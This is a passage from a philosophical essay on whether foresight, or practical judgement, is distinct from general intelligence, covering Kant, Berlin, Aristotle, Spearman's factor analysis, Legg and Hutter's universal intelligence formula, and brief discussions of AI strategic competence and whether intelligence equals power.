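3. To use the second rule, she has to decide what counts as a loss. The fire brigade takes water without paying for it, so she consults a third rule, which tells her to leave out authorised uses.
4. She now has to decide whether washing the fire engines is an authorised use. Any further rule will raise a further question of the same sort.
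5. If every such decision required another rule, she would never finish, and nobody would ever apply a rule to anything.
6. But people do apply rules. So at some point they decide that a case falls under a rule without consulting another one.

Kant calls the ability to apply rules "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician, a judge or a ruler may know excellent rules, even well enough to teach them, and still misapply them.

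The argument is sound, but it proves only that knowing rules is never enough for using them. Judgement need not be mysterious, and rules might still describe what a person with good judgement does. A machine that sorts coins by letting the small ones drop through a slot puts every coin in the right tray without consulting any rules, and an engineer can explain exactly how it works. The official's last step, when she stops looking things up and decides, may be just as regular.

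The regress also arises in theoretical thinking. A student who knows Pythagoras's theorem still has to notice that a ladder leaning against a wall makes a right-angled triangle, and a rule for noticing this would start the same regress. Because Kant's argument is about applying any rule to any case, it supports a distinction between judgement and book learning. It doesn't separate practical from theoretical thinking, since mathematicians need judgement as much as political rulers do.

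The regress argument also doesn't show that nobody can teach judgement. People learn to swim from teachers, even though they can't learn it from a rulebook. Kant partly concedes this when he says that some physicians and judges go wrong only because they have had too little practice and seen too few examples. He calls examples the go-cart of judgement, meaning the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. But he also thinks examples do some harm, because they seldom fit a rule exactly and people who lean on them make less effort to understand the rule in general.

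Kant writes in a footnote that a lack of judgement is just what people ordinarily call stupidity, and that learned people often suffer from it. The engineer is highly trained, but her friends would probably still call her lawsuit against the landlord stupid. If Kant is right, intelligence in the everyday sense must include at least some judgement.

### What statesmen know

In *Political Judgement*, a BBC radio talk that the New York Review of Books printed in 1996, Isaiah Berlin (1957) asked what it is to be politically wise, or even just to know how to get things done. He answered that successful statesmen have a sense of what will work in a particular situation. They take in more detail than anyone could list and see it as a single pattern, with a feeling for "what fits with what, what springs from what, what leads to what". They also see the situation in terms of what they and other people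 can do to each other. He thought everybody does some of this to get through life, but Otto von Bismarck, who united Germany, did it over a much larger field and saw more of the possible courses of action, to a degree that is very nearly foresight.

Berlin thought that Newton, Einstein and Bertrand Russell conspicuously lacked practical judgement. He also compared Bismarck with Joseph II, an eighteenth-century emperor whom he considered politically inept, and guessed that Joseph was much better read and intellectually more distinguished. If Berlin is right, a person can be strong in one ability and weak in the other. But a list of famous names is weak evidence, because unworldly geniuses are more memorable than mathematicians who manage their affairs sensibly. Newton is also an odd example, because he ran the Royal Mint for more than 25 years and was good at catching counterfeiters, although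 he lost heavily when the South Sea Company's shares collapsed in 1720.

Berlin thought that no science could replace the gift, for several reasons. Some of the supposed laws of history were truisms, such as that reaction follows most revolutions, and events kept contradicting the rest. A statesman who asked experts to collect past cases like his own would get few, and what those cases had in common would be too little to help him and would probably arrive too late. A driver in a desperate hurry who comes to a rickety bridge can't stop to survey it, so knowledge of engineering helps him only if it has already become a half-instinctive skill. A reform that ends one abuse may also have effects in remote parts of society that no scientist could predict.

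Most of these are practical difficulties, which more data or quicker methods might ease. Berlin seems to accept this near the end of the talk. He tells a story in which someone asked Lord Salisbury, the Victorian prime minister, on what principle he decided whether to go to war. Salisbury answered that he decided whether to take an umbrella by looking at the sky. Berlin adds that people would condemn this as too subjective if there were a reliable science of political weather, but that such a science, even if possible in principle, is very far off. On this version of the view, people rely on judgement until they have a good theory.

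Elsewhere in the talk he makes a stronger claim, that theories are inherently unsuited to these situations and that better ones would not help. Judgement is different in kind only if this stronger claim is true, but his evidence mostly supports the weaker one.

Joseph Carlsmith (2012), in *The Bed, the Map and the Butterfly*, reads Berlin as a thinker about strategy and describes Berlin's "sense of reality" as a special, practical sort of intelligence. A strategist has to leave out most details without forcing the rest to fit a theory, and the bed and the map illustrate the two ways to fail. Procrustes, a robber in Greek myth, stretched his victims or cut their legs to fit his bed. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, an empire's cartographers make a map as large as the empire, which is useless. On Carlsmith's reading, someone with a sense of reality avoids both mistakes because they know which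 details matter. That is true, but it names the ability without explaining how such a person knows this.

Carlsmith himself complains that Berlin offers no guidance on how to develop the gift. He turns to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who distrusted rigid systems as much as Berlin did but thought that theory could train a commander's judgement before the battle. On this view, experienced statesmen have absorbed many theories, which shape what they notice even if they could not state them. Berlin said a theory of politics would be like a theory of tea-tasting or a science of architecture. Carlsmith replies that Chinese aristocrats did study tea-tasting, and that architecture students spend years on theory.

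If Carlsmith is right, theoretical intellect helps to build practical judgement. If two people have the same experience, the one who absorbs theories more easily should tend to develop better practical judgement. The two abilities could still be distinct, but they would be hard to separate in any one person.

Carlsmith also thinks that Berlin worried too much about rigid leaders and too little about pliable ones. Berlin admired statesmen who worked with the course of events, and he counted Churchill among the leaders who lacked a sense of reality. But events sometimes take a bad course, and then a country may need a leader who resists it. Either Churchill had more foresight than Berlin allowed, or stubbornness can sometimes substitute for foresight.

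### The prudent robber

Berlin says that successful statesmen have this gift "whether they are wicked or virtuous". Aristotle calls such an ability cleverness, the power to find and do whatever leads to one's aim. He says practical wisdom requires cleverness but also good character, because wicked people are mistaken about what is worth aiming at. A clever but wicked man can calculate correctly and get what he wanted, yet do himself great harm.

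Aquinas draws finer distinctions, between false, imperfect and full prudence. A robber who plans his robberies well has false prudence. A prudent businessman or sailor has true but imperfect prudence, because his goal is good but is not the goal of human life as a whole. Someone who judges correctly how to live but doesn't act on it also has imperfect prudence, so Aquinas would say the same of a prophet who sees what to do and does nothing. Full prudence belongs only to people who deliberate, judge and act well for the sake of a good life.

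Foresight doesn't involve judging whether a goal is worth pursuing, so a robber may have plenty of it. Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, which requires good goals, therefore doesn't show that foresight is a distinct ability.

Defenders of foresight should accept this and say that they mean the part of cleverness that is judgement. That suits a definition of intelligence, because people readily call a swindler intelligent. Aristotle treats cleverness as a real faculty, and some of what he says about practical wisdom also applies to it. A robber needs experience of particular banks, just as Pericles needed experience of particular Athenians. The difference between cleverness and practical wisdom is also smaller than it looks, since Aquinas holds that prudence sets only the means to life's ultimate ends, not the ends themselves. Most goals are also means to something else. The engineer,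 for example, wanted to win her lawsuit to be better off, so she chose that goal badly even by her own standards.

But accepting the label makes foresight look less like a distinct ability. Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from skill in making things partly by how we regard deliberate mistakes. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose is a better potter than one who spoils it by accident, whereas a person who acts badly on purpose is worse than one who does so by mistake. Foresight is a skill by this test, because an adviser whom a builder bribes to recommend the reservoir still sees as clearly as before that the town should repair its leaks. Without good ends, then, foresight looks more like the engineer's skill with gearboxes applied to larger matters.

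Character could still be a cause of good or bad foresight. Aristotle observes that pleasure and pain distort people's judgements about what to do, but not about the angles of a triangle. A vain minister will overrate plans that flatter him, and so serve even his own aims less well. This seems a better reason than the experience argument for expecting foresight to diverge from abstract reasoning, because two people with equal reasoning ability and experience may differ greatly in how far their wishes distort their estimates. But it would make foresight partly a matter of temperament, and few people would call a calm temperament a kind of intelligence.

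### Judgement or luck

Berlin ends his talk by remarking that people of good judgement seem, mysteriously, to enjoy more luck than others. One explanation is that people credit a statesman with good judgement because his gambles succeeded, in which case the lucky will automatically seem to have it. Suppose 1,000 ministers each make five great decisions by tossing a coin, with an even chance of being right each time. About 31 of them will be right all five times and will be credited with exceptional judgement. Explaining good judgement by good character doesn't help much, because, as *Isaiah Berlin and the Aesthetics of Judgment* points out, good character seems just as elusive, and the explanation risks being circular.

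Berlin doesn't judge leaders only by whether they succeeded. Napoleon lost most of an army in Russia and died in exile, yet Berlin lists him among the leaders who understood their material. He also calls Lenin inept in the end, although Lenin took power and kept it. But Berlin doesn't explain how anyone could have told the two kinds of leader apart beforehand, so a sceptic may suspect that the lists reflect Berlin's tastes.

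Aristotle has a better answer, which is that reaching the right result by a false syllogism is not good deliberation. If the café owner had turned down the second site because a fortune-teller disliked its street number, he would have avoided ruin without showing any judgement. Good deliberation has to reach the right course for the right reasons, and other people can examine those reasons whether or not the plan succeeds.

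Berlin can't fully use this answer, because he thought Bismarck understood European politics without any conscious inference, as far as anyone knows. Aristotle denies that good deliberation is skill at guessing, since guessing is quick and involves no reasoning, while deliberation takes time. If Bismarck had no reasons he could have given, there is nothing to examine.

Even so, researchers can test a gift that its owner can't explain, and Berlin's comparison with tea-tasting suggests how. They could give a taster twenty pairs of unlabelled cups and ask her which cup in each pair holds the Darjeeling. If she is right at least 18 times, she is almost certainly not guessing, because a guesser would do that well only about once in 5,000 attempts.

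Statesmen make too few major decisions for us to separate skill from luck by results alone. Bismarck fought three wars on the way to German unification and won them all, but if each had been an even bet, one minister in eight would have done the same by luck. Each war also involved many smaller judgements, for example that Russia would stay out, or that a lenient peace would keep Austria from joining France later. Where letters recorded such judgements before the outcome, historians could count how many were right, much as forecasting tournaments now do with living people. To tell whether successful ministers had better judgement, they would also have to read the letters of ministers who lost.

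## The view that foresight is general ability plus knowledge

On this view, foresight is general cognitive ability, or *g*, applied to what a person has learned. Choosing a course of action requires remembering similar cases, working out consequences, and predicting how other people will react, and these draw on the same abilities as tracing a fault in a gearbox. A café owner may judge a lease better than an engineer because he has spent years thinking about rents and the lunch trade, while she has hardly thought about her landlord. So even if historians could show that successful ministers judged better than unsuccessful ones, this would not show that the ministers had a separate ability. Bismarck may just have been very intelligent and known a great deal about European courts.

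Psychologists have had a similar argument over "practical intelligence", Robert Sternberg's name for an ability to handle everyday problems, which he distinguishes from academic intelligence. Russell Warne, in a book chapter on the website of the test company Riot IQ, replies that everything Sternberg ascribes to practical intelligence describes *g*. Gottfredson (2003) wrote in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* that the theory's main empirical claims rest mostly on an "illusion of evidence" and selective reporting. On Sternberg's side, Grigorenko and colleagues accept in *Academic and practical intelligence* that conventional tests predict performance to some degree in many situations, but argue that people who use a set of mental processes well in one context may not do so in another. A defender of the reductive view can agree, since people know more about some contexts than others.

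General ability matters outside the classroom. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) reports that it predicts job performance better than any other ability and better than experience. However, SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* describes later work in which structured interviews may be a better predictor.

Warne says some clever people are impractical because of their motivation or personality, and because *g* correlates imperfectly with practical skill. The imperfect correlation explains more of these cases than one might expect. Suppose *g* and foresight both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.7, an illustrative figure. About one in twenty people in the top tenth for *g* would still have below-average foresight. A country with 50 million adults would have about 250,000 such people, so most people would know somebody like the engineer.

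### How *g* comes out of a table

Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared how about two dozen boys at a preparatory school ranked in four subjects, in musical talent, and in telling notes of similar pitch apart. He found these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
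| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and with one exception they fall or stay level as one reads down a column. A single shared factor would produce roughly this pattern. If two tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their own correlations with the factor, which psychologists call their loadings. Let the loadings of classics, French and English be *a*, *b* and *c*. Then

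*ab* = 0.83, *ac* = 0.78, *bc* = 0.67.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.97, so *a* is about 0.98. Then *b* is 0.84 and *c* is 0.79.

This proves little so far, because three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution. A stronger test is whether the same loadings predict correlations with other subjects. Music correlates with classics at 0.63, so its loading should be 0.63 / 0.98 = 0.64. It should then correlate with English at 0.79 × 0.64 = 0.51, which is what Spearman found, and with French at 0.54, where he found 0.57. Maths fits less well, because its predicted correlation with French is 0.60 and the actual one is 0.67. Modern software chooses the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table, and psychologists now add further factors for groups of similar tests.

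A good fit does not show that *g* is a single mental ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that many small, independent skills could produce the same table of correlations if each test drew on a random share of them. For example, a test that used 64% of the skills and one that used 49% would correlate, on average, at √0.64 × √0.49 = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is again a product of two loadings.

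The reductive view doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Deciding what to do probably draws on a large share of people's skills, so on Thomson's account it should correlate strongly with *g* even though no single ability underlies either.

### One trait with two names

Spearman also measured something close to foresight. At a village school, he asked the two oldest children, separately and without warning, to rank the others by "sharpness and common sense out of school". The children's ability to tell similar sounds, lights and weights apart correlated about equally with their common sense (0.39) and their cleverness at school (0.36), and Spearman saw no point in treating the two separately. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated the correlation between common sense and general intelligence at 0.98.

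This evidence is weak because there were only 24 children, nobody observed them making decisions, and those who did well in class may simply have gained a reputation for good sense outside it. Spearman's correction, which divides the observed correlation by an estimate of how reliable the measurements are, also raised correlations a great deal. In the same village, it put the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination slightly above 1, which is impossible.

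But he was right to ask whether common sense and school cleverness were different things. Treating one trait as two because it has two names is now called the *jangle fallacy*, a term from Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927). According to Wikipedia, Kelley had in mind "intelligence" and "achievement", which people treated as distinct although measures of them overlapped heavily. Critics make the same complaint about some tests of emotional intelligence, which they say mostly measure personality or ordinary IQ.

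"Foresight" may be another example, if tests of it and tests of *g* turn out to rank people in nearly the same order.

The opposite mistake, the *jingle fallacy*, is to treat two things as one because they share a name. Someone commits it by arguing that foresight is intelligence and intelligence is *g*, so foresight is *g*. The two premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

### The traveller and the map

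Colin, who is slow at walking and at puzzles, has to cross a moor before dark. He has a good map, which shows a bog across the direct route and a footbridge two miles upstream. Priya is much quicker at both but has no map, and she heads straight for the bog. In the earlier formula, the map gives Colin his options (A), their chances of success (p) and their costs (c), so his judgement about paths on the moor is excellent. In the next valley, which his map doesn't cover, his judgement is probably worse than Priya's. His general ability is the same in both places, so foresight must depend partly on how well a person knows the terrain.

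A whole profession can get better at prediction by gaining knowledge. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, notes that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until forecasters learned from modern meteorological theory what to look for. Their forecasts improved without them needing to become more intelligent.

Some of the knowledge that foresight depends on is unwritten. *Tacit Knowledge* describes a military commander who learned from experience, not in a classroom, to handle problems himself and consult his boss only when he had to, because this gave the boss fewer chances to micromanage. A more intelligent officer in her first week might well report every problem and be micromanaged as a result.

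The map argument may seem to prove too much. A weak student with the answer key will get full marks in a maths exam, but nobody concludes that mathematical ability is a relation between a student and an exam. Examiners forbid answer keys because they want to know what students can work out for themselves. A defender of foresight can likewise say that the ability that matters is drawing the map oneself.

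Sotala's paper gives a good example of this. Bill Flack, one of the most accurate amateurs in a large forecasting contest, had to judge whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Polonium decays quickly, so he first had to find out whether scientists could still detect it years later. After reading a report that a teammate had found, he decided that they could. Then he listed ways the polonium might have got there. Israel could have poisoned Arafat, his Palestinian enemies could have done so, or somebody could have contaminated the body after his death to incriminate Israel. Each possibility made a positive result more likely, as did the fact that only one of two European teams had to find polonium.

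Flack drew his own map, so good judgement can't consist only of being given one. But most of what he did looks like general ability. He understood a technical report, remembered who Arafat's enemies were and saw how the possibilities added up. He also had the habit of asking what would have to be true for the answer to be yes. Other people can learn that habit, so a defender of the reductive view can count it as knowledge.

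However, someone else gave Flack his question, whereas nobody asked the café owner whether his landlord would accept a lower rent. No one can survey everything, so a person mapping their options has to decide where to look. If some people are consistently better at this than others with the same *g* and experience, the reductive view is incomplete.

A defender can also easily make the view true by definition. Suppose Ruth, who never thought of repairing the town's leaks, does as well as Omar on every IQ test. The defender can say she must have lacked some piece of knowledge, and can say the same about anyone's mistake. To test the claim, somebody would have to give Ruth and Omar the same training and the same file on the town's pipes. If Ruth still missed the best options year after year, *g* and knowledge would not explain the difference.

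### How experience gives people an eye

Aristotle said that experience gives older people "an eye" for what they cannot prove. Sotala's account of expertise explains how ordinary learning could produce such an eye. It draws heavily on the psychologist Gary Klein and has two parts, recognising patterns and running mental simulations. A firefighter who recognises a typical garage fire knows at once what to aim for, which signs to watch, what to expect next and how people usually respond. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter has to imagine how each action would turn out, for example whether a rescue harness attached in a certain place would put dangerous force on the wearer. Bismarck's feeling for "what springs from what" could be the same skill applied to governments.

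General ability seems to limit people's mental simulations. Klein found that these usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, and he suspects that the limit comes from working memory, which IQ tests also measure. Even a small simulation can be useful, though. When Poland moved to a market economy, one professor predicted the results fairly well by simulating inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, didn't simulate anything and relied mostly on their ideology. Unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would. He could add the government's caution to his next model.

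People need this kind of correction to learn from practice. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts do not. Weather forecasters repeat the same task every day and soon find out whether it rained, whereas intelligence analysts may face a different case each time and often never learn the right answer.

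The engineer's case fits this account well. When she repairs a gearbox, she knows within the hour whether she was right. She changes jobs perhaps five times in her career and never finds out how the offers she turned down would have gone. So she could become excellent at repairs and remain poor at choosing employers without lacking any special ability.

But this makes it hard to explain how anyone becomes good at grand strategy. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman agreed that intuition is trustworthy only where there are stable regularities that people have had a chance to learn, and they thought long-term political forecasting offered practically none. They did, however, class warfare with poker as a field where good moves reliably improve the odds. A defender of the reductive view can say that great statesmen were mostly lucky, or that they learned their judgement on smaller decisions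 with quicker results and then applied it to large ones.

### Strength, and strategy in machines

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai hopes that AI systems will carry over skill from lower-level strategy to high-level strategy. Dai notes that reality gives little or no feedback on high-level strategy, but that high-level strategy is continuous with lower-level strategy, which is easier to train. Dai suggests deliberately working on AI systems' strategic competence, meaning their skill at high-level, long-range choices of what to do, so that they will recognise when it is too dangerous to keep improving themselves and help humans arrange a pause.

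Ben Goldhaber, who has written about AI advisers, likes the concept but expects strategic competence "to largely track general model capabilities". He thinks it will be harder to give different AI advisers shared methods of reasoning that people have good reason to trust, and that this will take deliberate work on auditing and institutions. Another commenter on Dai's post suggests that better general reasoning may be enough.

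If Goldhaber is right, developers will get strategic competence largely without separate effort, but it could still be distinct from general capability. Children's shoe sizes track their reading ability because both increase with age. In one of Spearman's groups, sharper senses seemed to go with lower intelligence, at a correlation of −0.39, but the correlation became +0.41 when he removed the effect of age, although the group was too small to show much. Newer AI models usually have more computing power and training data behind them, so their strategy and mathematics could improve together even if the two were separate abilities. Comparing models with the same general capability would be more informative.

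Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, gives a reason to expect mental abilities to correlate. He compares intelligence with physical strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, gripping, wrestling and so on. The word "strength" is useful only because these abilities correlate. It doesn't have to settle whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more but lose a fight between them. Alexander thinks intelligence is the same kind of concept. Scores on the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, nearly as closely as the grip strengths of a person's two hands, at 0.76.

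Alexander also mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. This is very high, but many people who are much worse at chess score higher. The reductive view explains his skill as a combination of high general ability and vast knowledge of chess. Great strategists may likewise have combined high ability with vast knowledge of politics or business.

Even if the comparison with strength is right, foresight could be a partly separate ability. Grip strength correlates with other kinds of strength, but rock climbers train it specifically.

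### Whether ability lies on one scale

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a dispute between realists and pluralists about intelligence. Realists believe that one universal process constitutes intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank different systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own environment, and that no common standard exists for ranking them. Realists regard *g* as a real capacity, while pluralists regard it as a useful statistical construct.

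One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has gone and in which directions. This method would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are a better guide. Realists reply that ants and humans are solving the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "path planning" on the ant. Pluralists should welcome the map argument, since it also makes good judgement depend on the terrain.

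Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, apply a similar view to machines. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that any way of weighing all the possible goals and environments against each other is arbitrary. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. One such error doesn't show that a system is stupid, any more than optical illusions show that humans are. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that the system is good at anything else. If they are right, an AI system might plan a complicated supply chain brilliantly and still miss an option that would be obvious to a shop assistant.

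Whether the engineer or the café owner ranks higher depends on how the two abilities are weighted. Suppose the engineer scores 9 out of 10 for solving problems and 3 for choosing what to do, and the café owner scores 4 and 7. If the two scores count equally, she has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If choosing counts double, he does, 6 to 5.

But the weights only matter because these two people have such uneven scores. If the two abilities were strongly correlated, whoever was better at one would usually be better at the other, and changing the weights would seldom change who came out ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that IQ tests may measure something that correlates with broader abilities in humans, but they deny that the correlation must hold for other kinds of mind. So a person could accept their view of machines and still think that human foresight is mostly *g* plus knowledge.

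Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. "Foresight" would have the same problem unless people with better judgement about cafés also tended to have better judgement about rockets, as performance in classics correlated with performance in music in Spearman's table.

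## The view that intelligence is success in reaching goals

Legg and Hutter tried to build a single scale that could rank an ant, a café owner and a chess program, which pluralists doubt is possible. They based it on their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, which is now the most common definition in writing about AI. They had noticed that many psychologists' definitions describe somebody who succeeds at something in surroundings they don't fully know in advance. On this view, the café owner is more intelligent than the engineer if he would reach more goals across many different situations.

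### The formula

The mathematical version of the definition is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action (or gives each possible action a probability).
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's task is always to collect reward, so the environment sets the goal by determining what earns it.
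- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect, on average, in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total cannot exceed 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that follow computable rules, including rules that involve chance.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
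- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. People who answer 10 are assuming that the simpler rule is more likely, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to make the same kind of guess.

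*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reads the definition as a measure of performance in decision making, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A small example shows how much the weights matter.

### Two small games

Suppose there are only two environments, both adapted from Legg and Hutter's paper. In the first, the switching game, the agent presses "up" or "down" each round. From the second round on, it earns 2^(−k) in round k if its move differs from the previous one, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always switches earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

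The other game takes place at a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom in round k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down whatever it does, and sliding in round k earns 2^(−k). Resting forever earns 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16. Climbing at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

Machine A remembers its last move but looks only at the next reward. It plays the switching game perfectly but never climbs the slide. Machine B looks two rounds ahead but keeps no record of its moves. It always climbs the slide, but in the switching game it can do no better than choose at random, which earns 1/4 on average. Say the switching game takes 3 bits to describe and the slide takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

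| | Switching game (weight 1/8) | Slide (weight 1/32) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.064 |
| Machine B | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.042 |

Machine A scores higher, although only Machine B plans ahead. If the slide took 3 bits to describe and the switching game 5, Machine B would score higher, with 0.049 against Machine A's 0.023. The real complexities depend on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent. They expect this to matter little for very capable agents if the reference machine is simple.

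Nobody can calculate a real agent's score, because no program can work out K for every environment. But the formula clearly implies that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score below some machine-learning programs, since so much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

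The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical one called AIXI. It cannot see the future, so at each step it considers every environment that fits what has happened so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The best possible achiever of goals is therefore an agent with excellent judgement about where each action leads, which is very close to foresight.

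### The skill behind the success

Some writers who share this general view define intelligence by that judgement instead of by its results. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He wanted to argue that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a machine that cared only about counting the grains of sand on a beach could be extremely intelligent. Aristotle would have refused to call it practically wise, but it might have as much foresight as anyone.

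Bostrom's wording is much closer to foresight than to success, but people who use it don't always stick to it. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* uses "intelligence" to mean three things: this skill, the ability to do most of the mental tasks that humans can do, and a quantity on a single scale. Evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the others.

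Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on machines that learn from reward, told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. He said that predicting accurately is not a real goal because it doesn't change the world. Legg and Hutter similarly write that success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". But Sutton also likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The other parts presumably include physical strength and money, so McCarthy's definition distinguishes intelligence from success.

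### Knowing the destination but not the turns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, asks in *Belief in Intelligence* what it means to believe that someone is intelligent. He can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game, but not which moves Kasparov will make, because anyone who could predict those would play as well as Kasparov. He also couldn't tell from a single position how Kasparov's next move would differ from an ordinary grandmaster's.

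A visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport is in the same position. She doesn't know the city, so she can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but she is confident that they will arrive. Yudkowsky says she has to believe that the friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city. Yudkowsky treats that knowledge as a relation between the friend and the city, much as Colin's good judgement about the moor depended on his map.

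This list already separates drive and knowledge from planning. If the visitor misses her flight, her friend may not have cared, may not have known the roads, may have planned badly, or may have had a flat tyre. Only bad planning would clearly count against his intelligence.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a system isn't necessarily intelligent just because we can predict its result without predicting its steps. Anyone can predict that a room with its thermostat set to 20 °C will stay near 20 °C, without knowing when the heating will come on. A pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom by a path that nobody can predict. One reply was that water under gravity never flows uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. Machine A has the same limitation, since it never gives up a small reward now to climb the slide.

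Yudkowsky agrees that intelligence is only one kind of *optimisation process*, a term he also applies to natural selection. He measures the power of such a process by how rare its results are. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one it reached, that is 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But this measures success, which can come from wealth as well as intelligence. One reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve much more than Einstein.

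*Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises Yudkowsky's October 2008 solution, which was to divide optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that the division was "handwaving", and that he may have to settle for ranking minds by which does better with the same resources. He still wants to count resources somehow, because natural selection produced marvellous designs but took billions of years and a vast number of trials.

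Legg and Hutter disagree with him about computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. This seems right for resources inside the agent, but dividing by the bank account, which is outside the agent, seems much more reasonable.

The bank account is also awkward for the foresight view, for the same reason as Colin's map. Unless we compare people who have the same information, it implies that the village idiot has more foresight than Einstein, at least about money.

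### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), Dwarkesh Patel recounts that someone asked him what intelligence is, and he gave almost the same definition as Legg and Hutter. The person then asked whether this definition made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

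Patel considers defining intelligence instead as something like skill at manipulating abstract concepts. By that definition, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since "the physicists are not running the world". He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

Patel's explanation is that power comes mostly from authority and trust. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority, and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate. Games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning, whereas real power depends on getting many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms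 to outcompete all others in the usual capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will take over by outthinking everybody else.

Authority explains what an office-holder can do better than it explains how he got the office. Stalin was a cobbler's son, and he had to beat able rivals who started with at least as much standing in the party. That may have taken a lot of judgement about people. One reader of the essay suggested that it may also have taken luck, since history happened only once and small accidents could have put someone else in charge of the Soviet Union.

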